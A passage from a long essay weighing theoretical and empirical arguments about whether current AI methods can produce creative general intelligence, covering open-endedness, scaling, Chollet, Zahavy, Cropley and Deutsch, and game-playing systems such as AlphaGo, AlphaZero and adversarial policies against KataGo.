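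Edward Hughes and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, built a definition that handles part of this in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

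- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will eventually meet artifacts that are harder to predict than any given earlier one.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A clock fails the novelty condition. A fair coin fails both conditions, since the expected error stays at one bit per toss however many tosses the observer has seen. A research field with good textbooks plausibly meets both. Hughes and colleagues counted AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow, and the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended, because they learned from a fixed body of data. They argue that any superhuman general intelligence would have to be open-ended, that open-ended algorithms exist, and that large pretrained models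 now supply the broad sense of what people find interesting that those algorithms lacked. They conclude that the ingredients for a system that is open-ended to a human observer are in place, and they name reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation, and evolutionary search as ways of combining them.

The definition improves on "keeps surprising us" because it separates discovery from noise in a way that one could at least try to measure. However, whether the discoveries are interesting depends on the choice of ℓ, which the formula leaves open. A system that invented ever more intricate tax codes could meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues leave this choice to the observer, which is reasonable for a system meant to serve people. The novelty condition also covers an endless future, so no finite run can prove that a system meets it, and a system that has been inventive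 for a month may soon stop. A language model, one of the proposed ingredients, learns what counts as interesting from what people have already written. It should be good at telling a promising variation from a dull one, but it is much less clear whether it would recognise a promising idea that everyone in its training data had dismissed.

### Predicting text well enough

The scaling argument needs no special reward or definition of novelty. Suppose text comes from some process with true probabilities p, and a model assigns probabilities q. The model's average error when it predicts text is H(p) + KL(p‖q), where H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself and KL(p‖q) is the extra error from q being different from p, which is zero only when the two match exactly. People produce text by thinking, sometimes creatively, so the argument concludes that a model that keeps getting better at prediction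 must come to reproduce that thinking in some form. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. For example, to predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out who committed the crime.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave what may be the most developed recent version of the argument, also to Patel, in February 2026. He calls it the big blob of compute hypothesis. He said that clever new techniques matter little compared with computing power, the amount, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep improving with scale. Predicting text is one such objective, and reinforcement learning toward a goal is another. Language models began to generalise when developers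 trained them on the full variety of the internet, and he expects reinforcement learning to do the same as the range of training tasks widens. This position is stronger than one based on prediction alone, because reinforcement learning can reward answers that no person has written.

One problem is that training could bring a model's average loss very close to its minimum and still leave almost all of the rare insights in its training data unlearned. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a real insight, and that an insightful writer would give it a probability of one half, while the model gives it one in a thousand. The model's loss on that token is about 9 bits higher than the writer's, which adds only 0.000009 bits per token to the average over a million tokens. The mathematics does not imply that a model learns rare, valuable thinking early in training. Improving ordinary prediction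 might still teach it, if both rely on the same internal machinery, but whether they do is an empirical question.

A second worry is that the training text limits what a model can create. Chutaux (2026), in *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, agrees that creative behaviour emerges in generative models, but only relative to the world their data define, which shapes what they can represent, recombine and invent. When she trained an image generator on pictures alone, its output stayed close to the pictures. Conditioning it on literary texts of the same period gave more varied forms. The experiment is small, but it suggests a reply in defence of scaling. If creativity is relative to a domain, then a model trained on nearly everything people have written has a very large domain, including many fields nobody has yet connected. A blog post, *AI is capable of creativity*,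 notes that people also mostly solve problems like the ones they have seen and write with familiar elements of language, though it allows that new fields of research are different. Reinforcement learning strengthens this reply because it trains on results as well as text, and the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 show that the combination can reach results no person had written down. Those proofs, however, come from areas where a program can check the answer.

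### From "could" to "will"

A neural network with enough memory can carry out any computation, so if human creativity is a computation, some setting of the weights would produce it. The argument from reward and the argument from prediction both assume a system that already maximises reward or matches p exactly, and infer its abilities from that. This leaves open how training would reach such a system. Blind search would be hopeless, because there are 2^1000 (about 10^301) programs of just 1,000 bits, which is very short for a program.

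Whether a search method succeeds depends on what fraction of the candidates it proposes are good. Lenat reported that in chip design, about one in 500 of EURISKO's plausible candidates was an interesting device. He wrote that at one in a billion the task would not have suited automation in the 1980s, and at one in five nobody would have needed the program. Computers are now enormously faster, and pretrained models propose far better candidates than Lisp edits did, so many searches that were out of reach are now practical. This is the best reason to think existing methods go further than the sceptics of the 1980s supposed. But good candidates must also be common enough in fields where nobody can count them, and among changes to the search method itself. EURISKO stored its own control program as concepts it could modify, so its search space always included better versions of itself, but Lenat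 reported that its attempts to change that code always ended in bugs.

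## Theory: arguments that something is missing

Most critics of existing methods accept that a computer program could be creative. They doubt that these methods will lead to one, because they think the methods lack a particular ability, but they disagree about which ability is missing.

### Limits built into neural networks

Sublime (2024) argued in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, whatever people build with them. The argument rests on a review of game-playing programs, image generators and chat assistants, and Sublime (2025) presented it again at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Some of the limits Sublime listed have held up much better than others.

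- A network has a fixed format for its input and output, so it cannot connect itself to anything new. This is still true of the network but matters much less. Text can contain computer code, and an agent program that runs the code gives a language model the use of whatever a computer can reach.
- Training needs an objective that has a derivative. This was already wrong in 2024, because reinforcement learning needs only the derivative of the model's own probabilities. If a model gives answer a with probability π(a) and the answer earns R(a), training follows the average of R(a) × ∇log π(a), and R can be a bare 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Sublime's related point, that for many tasks nobody can write down a good score at all, still holds.
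- Networks cannot learn hard rules and symbols. AlphaProof gets around this by pairing a network with software that enforces the rules of logic, though the network on its own still follows no rule with certainty.
- Changing a network's design means training it again from scratch. Developers mostly still face this, and pay for it. A more serious problem for creativity is that a model's weights stay the same while people use it, so it does not learn from its own work unless software saves notes for it.
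- Each system handles a narrow range of tasks. Sublime's proof was that the review needed three categories of system. That proof has expired, since one general-purpose model now converses, programs, proves theorems and interprets pictures.
- Assistants fail on very simple problems. They still do in places. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, described a benchmark called Humanity's Sixth Sense, with 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6.

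Sublime also argued that a system cannot bootstrap itself to general intelligence by training on its own output, because each round must bring smaller gains. The argument uses a quantity L, which is positive if a trained system can handle more than its examples covered and zero if it has only memorised them. Sublime assumes that L never falls as the examples become more numerous and representative, and that L tends to zero as they increase without limit. Taken literally, these assumptions imply that no network has ever generalised, because a quantity that never falls and tends to zero can never be above zero. This contradicts the article's own acceptance that some networks do generalise.

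A charitable reading is that returns diminish. They probably do, but that leaves open how capable a system can become before it stops improving, which is the question for creative AGI. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that used no human games, could have levelled off at any strength, and Sublime's own account puts it beyond every human player.

### Skill and what it cost

AlphaGo Zero reached that level after about 196 million games against itself. Sublime converts this to roughly 44,750 years of human play, at two hours a game. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, proposed a definition of intelligence centred on how much practice a system needs to learn a skill.

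In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), which Budd and Scarfe summarise, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because designers can produce it by supplying enough data or, as with a calculator, by building in the knowledge. Chollet also grades generalisation as local when a system copes with expected variation in a single task, broad when it copes with surprises across related tasks, and extreme when it copes with entirely new tasks across wide domains. In his ARC puzzles, a solver sees two to five pairs of grids and must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports his remark that OpenAI's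 focus on language models set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years.

An inefficient learner can still make discoveries. AlphaGo needed a great deal of practice, but that didn't make its famous move any worse. Efficiency matters where practice is impossible, as in a new branch of mathematics with no examples to learn from and no simulator to play in. So Chollet's argument bears mainly on breadth, meaning whether one system can work in unfamiliar fields.

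Chollet's measure of intelligence also leaves unclear what to count as a language model's experience. Suppose a model learns an invented game from three examples in its prompt. It learned very efficiently if we count only those examples, but very inefficiently if we also count the trillions of words it saw in pretraining. Evolution also gives a child built-in knowledge, and we don't count the ancestors' experience as the child's. Chollet separates built-in knowledge from experience, but pretraining resembles both, so our judgment of language models depends on which we count it as.

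One solution is to make the new task so unlike anything in the training text that accounting for that text hardly matters. This is the idea behind the unfamiliar interactive games in ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the test. But Budd and Scarfe point out that Chollet's framework leaves out agency. A system could get a perfect score, and learn any skill in minutes, without ever choosing a problem for itself. Chollet regards setting one's own goals as beyond fluid intelligence, while Kenneth Stanley, whose novelty search dropped goals altogether, thinks pursuing interesting things for their own sake is central to intelligence.

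### Interpolation

A related claim is that networks only interpolate, and so fail outside the range of their training examples. Budd and Scarfe quote a 2025 textbook on evolving neural networks to this effect. For example, a small network of the most common type, trained on y = x² using only values of x between −1 and 1, will fit the curve closely inside that range. Beyond x = 1, nothing in the training data makes the network's output keep curving, and it typically continues in a straight line at the slope it had there, about 2. At x = 3 the network therefore gives about 5, but the right answer is 9.

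With many dimensions, a new point rarely falls within the range of earlier ones. If 1,000 random points are each described by 10,000 independent numbers, the chance that another point drawn the same way falls within their range on every number is (999/1,001)^10,000, about two in a billion. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 numbers. Pixels are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but on a strict definition nearly every new photograph still requires extrapolation, and networks classify new photographs well.

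The usual answer is that real photographs lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that the network interpolates along this surface. That seems right to many researchers, but it makes the claim hard to test, because whether an idea lies "between" known ones now depends on the representation the network has learned. Perelman applied tools for studying flow to a question about shapes, and in a good enough representation his proof might lie between two familiar subjects. If that counts as interpolation, then interpolation can produce results as significant as his. To test the claim, researchers have to fix the training data and the target beforehand, as they did in an experiment on planetary orbits.

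The parabola also suggests a reply. A language model can write a one-line program that multiplies x by itself, and the program is right at 3 and at 3 million. Even if the network only interpolates among the programs it has seen, the program it writes extrapolates. The reply is partly consistent with Chollet's view, since he describes general intelligence as composing new programs on the fly for unseen tasks. But if the reply is right, the limits of a network need not be the limits of a system that can write and run code.

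### The jump to new axioms

Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, asked in *LLMs can't jump* whether a modern AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could invent general relativity. Zahavy concluded that current language models could not.

The argument uses three kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Each involves a rule, a case and a result. In the nineteenth-century search for unseen planets, the rule was that an unseen planet pulls its neighbours off their expected paths. Deduction applies the rule to a case (there is an unseen planet beyond Uranus) and predicts the result (Uranus strays). Induction infers the rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts with the rule and a surprising result (Uranus strays) and proposes the case (there is an unseen planet beyond Uranus). Astronomers found Neptune that way in 1846.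 They used the same reasoning to explain a drift in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best of several known kinds of explanation, but denies that they can perform "manipulative" abduction, in which a thinker works through an imagined situation and invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Einstein, for example, imagined a man falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see everything drop to the floor at the same rate. These thought experiments gave him his starting principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

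Zahavy argues that neither deduction nor induction could have supplied the principle. Deduction cannot produce the axioms it starts from. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and there was hardly any. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity pulls on agree to one part in a billion. The known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which drifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows. Mercury travels some 538 million arcseconds in that time, so the error is about one part in 12 million. Training changes a network in response to its errors, and here there was almost no error. A system that did respond would probably have proposed an extra planet to explain the drift, as astronomers did.

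This is a good argument against the theory that a machine finds new physics by reducing its prediction error. It does not show that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, as Zahavy claims. The missing error signal is a problem for training, but a trained model proposes ideas without any gradient, and it can then work out their consequences and compare them. There was also another signal, because the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations clashes with Newton's absolute time. Zahavy agrees that an AI could notice this clash, much as it would notice a bug in a program. Noticing the clash would not resolve it, as Zahavy says, but it would show where to look for a solution.

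Zahavy also anticipates an objection in the spirit of Schmidhuber's compression theory, that Einstein was compressing after all, since he merged the laws of gravity and inertia into one. Zahavy replies that the simplicity appeared only at the end. Einstein's 1913 draft theory had ten complicated equations and no clear geometric meaning, and Zahavy argues that a machine searching for short descriptions would have chosen Vulcan, the hypothetical planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. That would be true of a machine that accepted a change only if it immediately shortened the description. Search does not have to be so greedy. Lehman and Stanley's maze robots reached the exit through a search that did not reward getting closer to it.

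The remaining step is the claim that the jump requires physical experience, or a simulation of it. The evidence is one physicist's recollections of how he thought, including his remark that words seemed to play no part. Those recollections describe one route to the idea and don't rule out others. The thought experiment is easy to put into words, which is how everyone since has learned it. Text can mislead about falling, though. In Jules Verne's *Around the Moon* (1870), the travellers lose their weight gradually, until it vanishes at the point where the pulls of the Earth and the Moon balance. In fact they would have floated from the moment their craft left the cannon. A model with some working sense of falling might have caught the mistake.

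Zahavy's remedy is to give AI a world model, a learned simulator in which it can act. DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions, is an early example. An AI could cut the cable of a simulated lift and watch what happens. I doubt this would be enough. A simulator that obeys Newton's laws would show everything in the lift floating together, but physicists had known since Galileo that bodies fall alike. Einstein's contribution was to stop treating this as a coincidence and extend it to light and clocks, and a simulator would not take that step for the AI. If a feel for physical scenes does matter, language models may be acquiring some of it anyway. Clark thinks the more interesting thing about the score of 53.6 on Humanity's Sixth Sense is how well language models do at tasks that many people expected to need a different kind of system.

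Zahavy concedes two points that narrow the claim further. A language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, and the proposal for world models applies only to the physical sciences, because in mathematics a program can explore formal systems directly. Zahavy has therefore identified a real difficulty, finding new starting assumptions when the data do not require them, but has not proved that language models cannot overcome it.

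### Probable words

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour*, the creativity researcher David Cropley tried to derive a mathematical ceiling on the creativity of generative AI. According to the University of South Australia (2025), he concluded that expert-level creativity would need a new architecture whose ideas are not tied to past statistical patterns. PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* explains his reasoning with the sentence "The cat sat on the…", where "mat" fits well but is unsurprising, and "growling cloud" is surprising but makes no sense.

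Cropley treats creativity as novelty multiplied by effectiveness. If a word's effectiveness is its probability p, and its novelty is 1 − p, then its creativity is

C = p(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 0.5, where C reaches its maximum of 0.25. A model can therefore never score above 0.25 on a scale that runs up to 1, and Cropley equates that score with an average person. Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score only 0.09. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* quotes his view that AI "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

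The algebra is correct, but it applies equally to human writers. A novelist's next word also has some probability for a reader who knows the novelist's work, so if p(1 − p) measured creativity, no human writer could score above its maximum of 0.25 either.

It also measures the wrong thing, because p is the probability of a word, not of an idea. Suppose every word in a twenty-word sentence had a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole sentence would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million, although no single word in it was surprising. An improbable sentence can also express a common idea, since people can phrase the same idea in thousands of ways, each of them improbable. The probability that a model expresses an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and you can infer very little about that sum from the probability of the next word.

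A model's probabilities also change as it works. Good solutions, like good punchlines, often seem unlikely beforehand and inevitable afterwards. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 when asked to respond immediately, but 0.99 after several pages of reasoning. If novelty is judged before the reasoning and effectiveness after it, the score is (1 − 0.01) × 0.99, or about 0.98. A system can also exceed the ceiling by writing a thousand candidates and keeping the one that passes a check, because effectiveness then depends on the check and the model can give the successful candidate a low probability.

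The argument holds only for first drafts. A model that picks likely words, without intermediate reasoning or choosing among outputs, will tend to produce bland text. Even the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who thinks that AI is already creative or soon will be, grants in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that many of its products are derivative.

### Conjecture and criticism

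David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computation, thinks AI builders have the wrong theory of knowledge. His essay "Creative Blocks", published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), argues that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain. But he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that most people in it wrongly supposed that minds turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses, and that evidence can count against a theory but cannot produce one. He took the same position in a later essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019).

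No program known to Deutsch in 2012 worked that way, but many now seem to. A language model paired with a proof checker guesses, finds its mistakes and guesses again. Popper's phrase for how we learn, "trial and the elimination of error", is a fair description of reinforcement learning. In a LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay *Creative blocks*, one commenter argued that creativity has to be a kind of search, made more efficient by experience, because there is no other way to find an unprecedented solution.

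Deutsch's distinction can survive this in a narrower form. The guesses he has in mind are explanations, and good explanations have "reach". *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) defines reach as the range of inputs over which a theory predicts accurately, and contrasts it with game-playing systems that fail after a small change to the game. The criticism Deutsch describes also has no fixed standard. Scientists argue about what counts as a good answer as well as about the answers, whereas AlphaEvolve's scoring program stays as its users wrote it. EURISKO could in principle rewrite its own standards, but had little success with such changes. A language model can criticise a scoring rule in plain prose if someone asks it to, but Popper's philosophy can't settle whether that criticism is any good, which has to be tested by experiment.

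Deutsch also argues that we may lack only a single idea. Humans have this ability and chimpanzees do not, so the relatively few differences between their DNA must encode it. But the human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so those differences might have produced more of an old mechanism instead of a new one. That would support the case for scaling up existing methods.

Deutsch has since described evidence that would persuade him. At a meeting on 24 September 2025, reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the solution. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that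 this would be convincing, because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations. One objection is that most people could not solve quantum gravity, and Deutsch had already faced a similar objection in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The objection is weak because passing Altman's test would be enough to show general intelligence but isn't necessary for it, since people who never study physics still decide what to care about.

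### Curiosity and intention

Some philosophers would not call a machine creative even if it produced a theory of quantum gravity. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard accepts that ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E 2, as they were in 2023, made new and valuable things, but denies that they were creative. Holyoak (2026) quotes a 1949 version of this objection by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who required a machine not only to write something but also to know that it had written it and to take pleasure in its successes.

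Brainard argues that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to gain knowledge or understanding. In Brainard's example, two carpenters each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book, while the other starts with a vague idea, tries things and wants to see what she can make. Only the second is being creative, because only she is curious. Brainard also argues that a creative work has to reveal something about what its maker stands for. ChatGPT wrote a funny sonnet about cheese at Brainard's request, but nobody would conclude that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. The model had no interest in the subject and would not have written the poem unasked.

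Researchers can test part of this by observing behaviour. Brainard cites a principle from the philosopher Lani Watson, that someone who turns down free information about a subject is not curious about it. By that standard, agents with a built-in reward for learning, of the kind Schmidhuber proposed, show a simple curiosity, since they seek out information without being asked. Brainard's other evidence was ChatGPT's own statement that it has no preferences. That evidence is weak because, as Langland-Hassan notes, developers set up their assistants to deny being conscious, and a denial of preferences may have the same origin. Brainard also requires that the learning matter to the system, which no behaviour could settle.

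A wider group of philosophers thinks creativity requires intention. In Berys Gaut's example, a person knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to make a beautiful picture. The accident is not creative, so creativity seems to need someone who meant the result. Langland-Hassan replies that many artists do not mean their best work in that way. Neil Young has described stopping as soon as he catches himself thinking, and starting again when an idea comes out of nowhere. A guitar tuned to an open chord sounds harmonious when you strum it, and the harmony is neither accidental nor intended. Langland-Hassan thinks that training tunes a network much as a songwriter's life tunes the songwriter. This is a good reply to the paint example, but it works less well against the idea that the intention comes in afterwards, when the songwriter decides which of the unplanned lines to keep.

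Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, want to drop the requirement of intention. They argue that to call something creative is to infer that it has an ability, meaning an internal organisation that could produce new, valuable and surprising things again. Intentions are good evidence of that ability in people, but not the only possible evidence. On this account, the paint spill does not count because the clumsy visitor could not do it twice. They add that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news since about 2017, which they admit is not conclusive. I give this almost no weight, because the phrase may just name a kind of product, as "creative software" does.

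Most of these objections don't count against the possibility of creative AGI, except the one that a system must find its own problems. Brainard's one complaint about a product is that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't explain why they fold as they do. A better system could supply the explanation.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, criticises a commentary in *Nature* that claims language models already have general intelligence because they perform well enough across many domains. Salvaggio argues that judging the models by their products is circular, because engineers build them to give the outward signs of thought. This is a fair objection when the products are essays and conversation, where sounding insightful is much of what training rewards. It has little force against a result such as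 OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, because sounding right does not make a proof correct.

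## Game-playing systems: original moves and what happens when the game changes

Games such as Go and chess are the easiest place to check whether a machine has produced something original, because winning or losing settles whether an idea was good. Researchers can also change one thing about a game and see how the score changes, which shows how far the ability generalizes.

### How AlphaGo arrived at move 37

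*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had a similar design.

AlphaGo's policy network learned from nearly 30 million positions in online games between strong players. For any position, it gave each legal move a probability, called the prior, that a strong human would play it. In new positions, it picked the human's actual move 57 percent of the time. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. At first it memorised the results of the human games it trained on and did much worse on new ones, so the team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. AlphaGo also had a small, fast network that could play a position out to the end with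 rough moves.

The search ran many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step, a simulation followed the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + 5 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N is the number that have tried any move in that position. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which favours moves that people would play, shrinks as the search tries a move more often, and slowly grows while the search tries other moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the constant 5 gives considerably more exploration than earlier Go programs used. At the end of each simulation, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast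 playout and updated Q for every move along the way. When the search ended, it played the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits might be a fluke.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Because this prior was so low, the move started with almost no bonus in AlphaGo's search.

Suppose there are only two moves. The familiar one has a prior of 0.5 and a true value of 0.10, or a 55 percent chance of winning. The unlikely one has a prior of 0.0001 and a true value of 0.20, or a 60 percent chance. An untried move is valued at 0, and every simulation returns the true value. Apart from the prior of 0.0001 and the constant 5, these numbers are invented.

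| Simulations so far | Score of familiar move | Score of unlikely move |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| about 49,500 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| one more, on the unlikely move | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| about 99,000 | 0.116 | 0.200 |

For the first 49,500 simulations, the search only tries the familiar move. By then the unlikely move's bonus has grown enough for the search to try it once. The trial returns 0.20, so the search keeps going back, and after about 99,000 simulations the unlikely move has more visits and AlphaGo plays it. If the trial had returned 0.05, the unlikely move's score would have been 0.106 and the search would have gone straight back to the familiar move. Trying an unlikely move takes little computation, and a low prior delays a good move without ruling it out.

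A real search is messier, with about 250 legal moves and noisy estimates. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its prior, and that the same AlphaGo might not have played it every time because the playouts are random.

So the surprise came from the search and the value estimates, not from the network that imitated people. But AlphaGo played better when that network guided its search than when a stronger policy network, improved by self-play, did. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play had narrowed the stronger network toward a single best move.

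The figure of 1 in 10,000 is rough because it is a model's estimate of a very rare event. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, so by this measure his move was as original as AlphaGo's. It is also unclear whether move 37 decided the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and describes him stumbling at the end, when he had one minute per move. But the move was good, and the later program KataGo recommends it after one preliminary exchange in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). It also surprised experts. According to a summary from the American Go Association, the commentator Michael Redmond found nothing original in AlphaGo's play in the first game, "just plainly strong", but was taken aback by move 37 in the second.

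### AlphaZero and concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, so it learned its priors from its own play. Its search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training teaches the network to predict what the search chose and who won. The next search then starts from a better network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's design, also adds random noise to the priors during training games so that the search tries odd moves. Hassabis says AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and found interesting new strategies, although people had analysed the game heavily with computers for years.

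Much of what AlphaZero found was already known to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the network's internal activity. In Boden's terms, those ideas were new to the system but not to history.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that were new to people as well. In positions where AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play over others, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, then filtered the candidates in two ways.

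- The concept had to be teachable. An earlier, weaker AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in the concept's positions trained on a few examples, and had to improve on examples it had not seen. The procedure eliminated 97.6 percent of candidates.
- The concept had to be novel. The team kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

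Four grandmasters, who hold or have held world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, still without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
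| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. White can move a bishop straight to a good square, as one grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, attacking a knight and provoking Black to push a pawn, then retreats it to the good square. The pawn push weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a bishop and knight worth six together, and have the better position. Without the pawn push, the same sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are both old ideas, but the players found combining them for long-term gain "something new" and "not natural".

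Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had no control group of grandmasters who practised on other puzzles, so part of the gain could have come from learning to expect strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The reported standard error also looks too small. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula, gains on eight concepts, losses on two and no change on three give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that. Learning also failed at times. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

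Still, the result goes beyond move 37, since a single odd move could be a calculation that applies to only one position. Other players were able to apply these ideas to new positions, which is closer to what people mean by a new idea in chess. The ideas seem to be combinational in Boden's sense, since Schut and colleagues describe familiar strategies in unfamiliar settings.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

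To see whether professional Go changed as a whole, Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, and tracked how often players made moves nobody had played before. Both quality and novelty rose after superhuman programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises the result as a remarkable increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021, and according to *Computers and chess masters*, novel moves in this period also tended to be better.

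*Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that offer evidence on whether Go programs improve human play. Choi and colleagues found that players' decision quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Shin and colleagues compared professionals with players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to such programs. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

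A move that is new to the human record may still be one that a player memorised from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo Zero-like program much more often since 2017. Copying probably explains many of the new openings, so the study is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI makes people more inventive. It is better evidence that the programs' ideas are valuable, because professionals whose income depends on winning adopted them. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) looks at whole positions instead of single moves. It measures a position's tension by disturbing the board and seeing how KataGo's forecast of who will own each point changes. The measure stays stable when KataGo's search depth varies tenfold. Measures like this could help to distinguish players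 who understand difficult positions from players who have memorised the answers.

### Losing to a weak player

Self-play should remove a program's weaknesses, because its copies can learn any trick that beats it. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

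"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes adversaries trained with AlphaZero's method, except that they played against frozen copies of KataGo instead of themselves. In its search, each adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary won. The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

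Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones joined in a ring, which KataGo does not defend until the adversary can capture all of it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which already makes it much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched version searching 10 million positions per move, it still won 72 percent. Amateurs beat the adversary, but human experts learned its ring strategy and used it, without computer help, to beat several superhuman programs.

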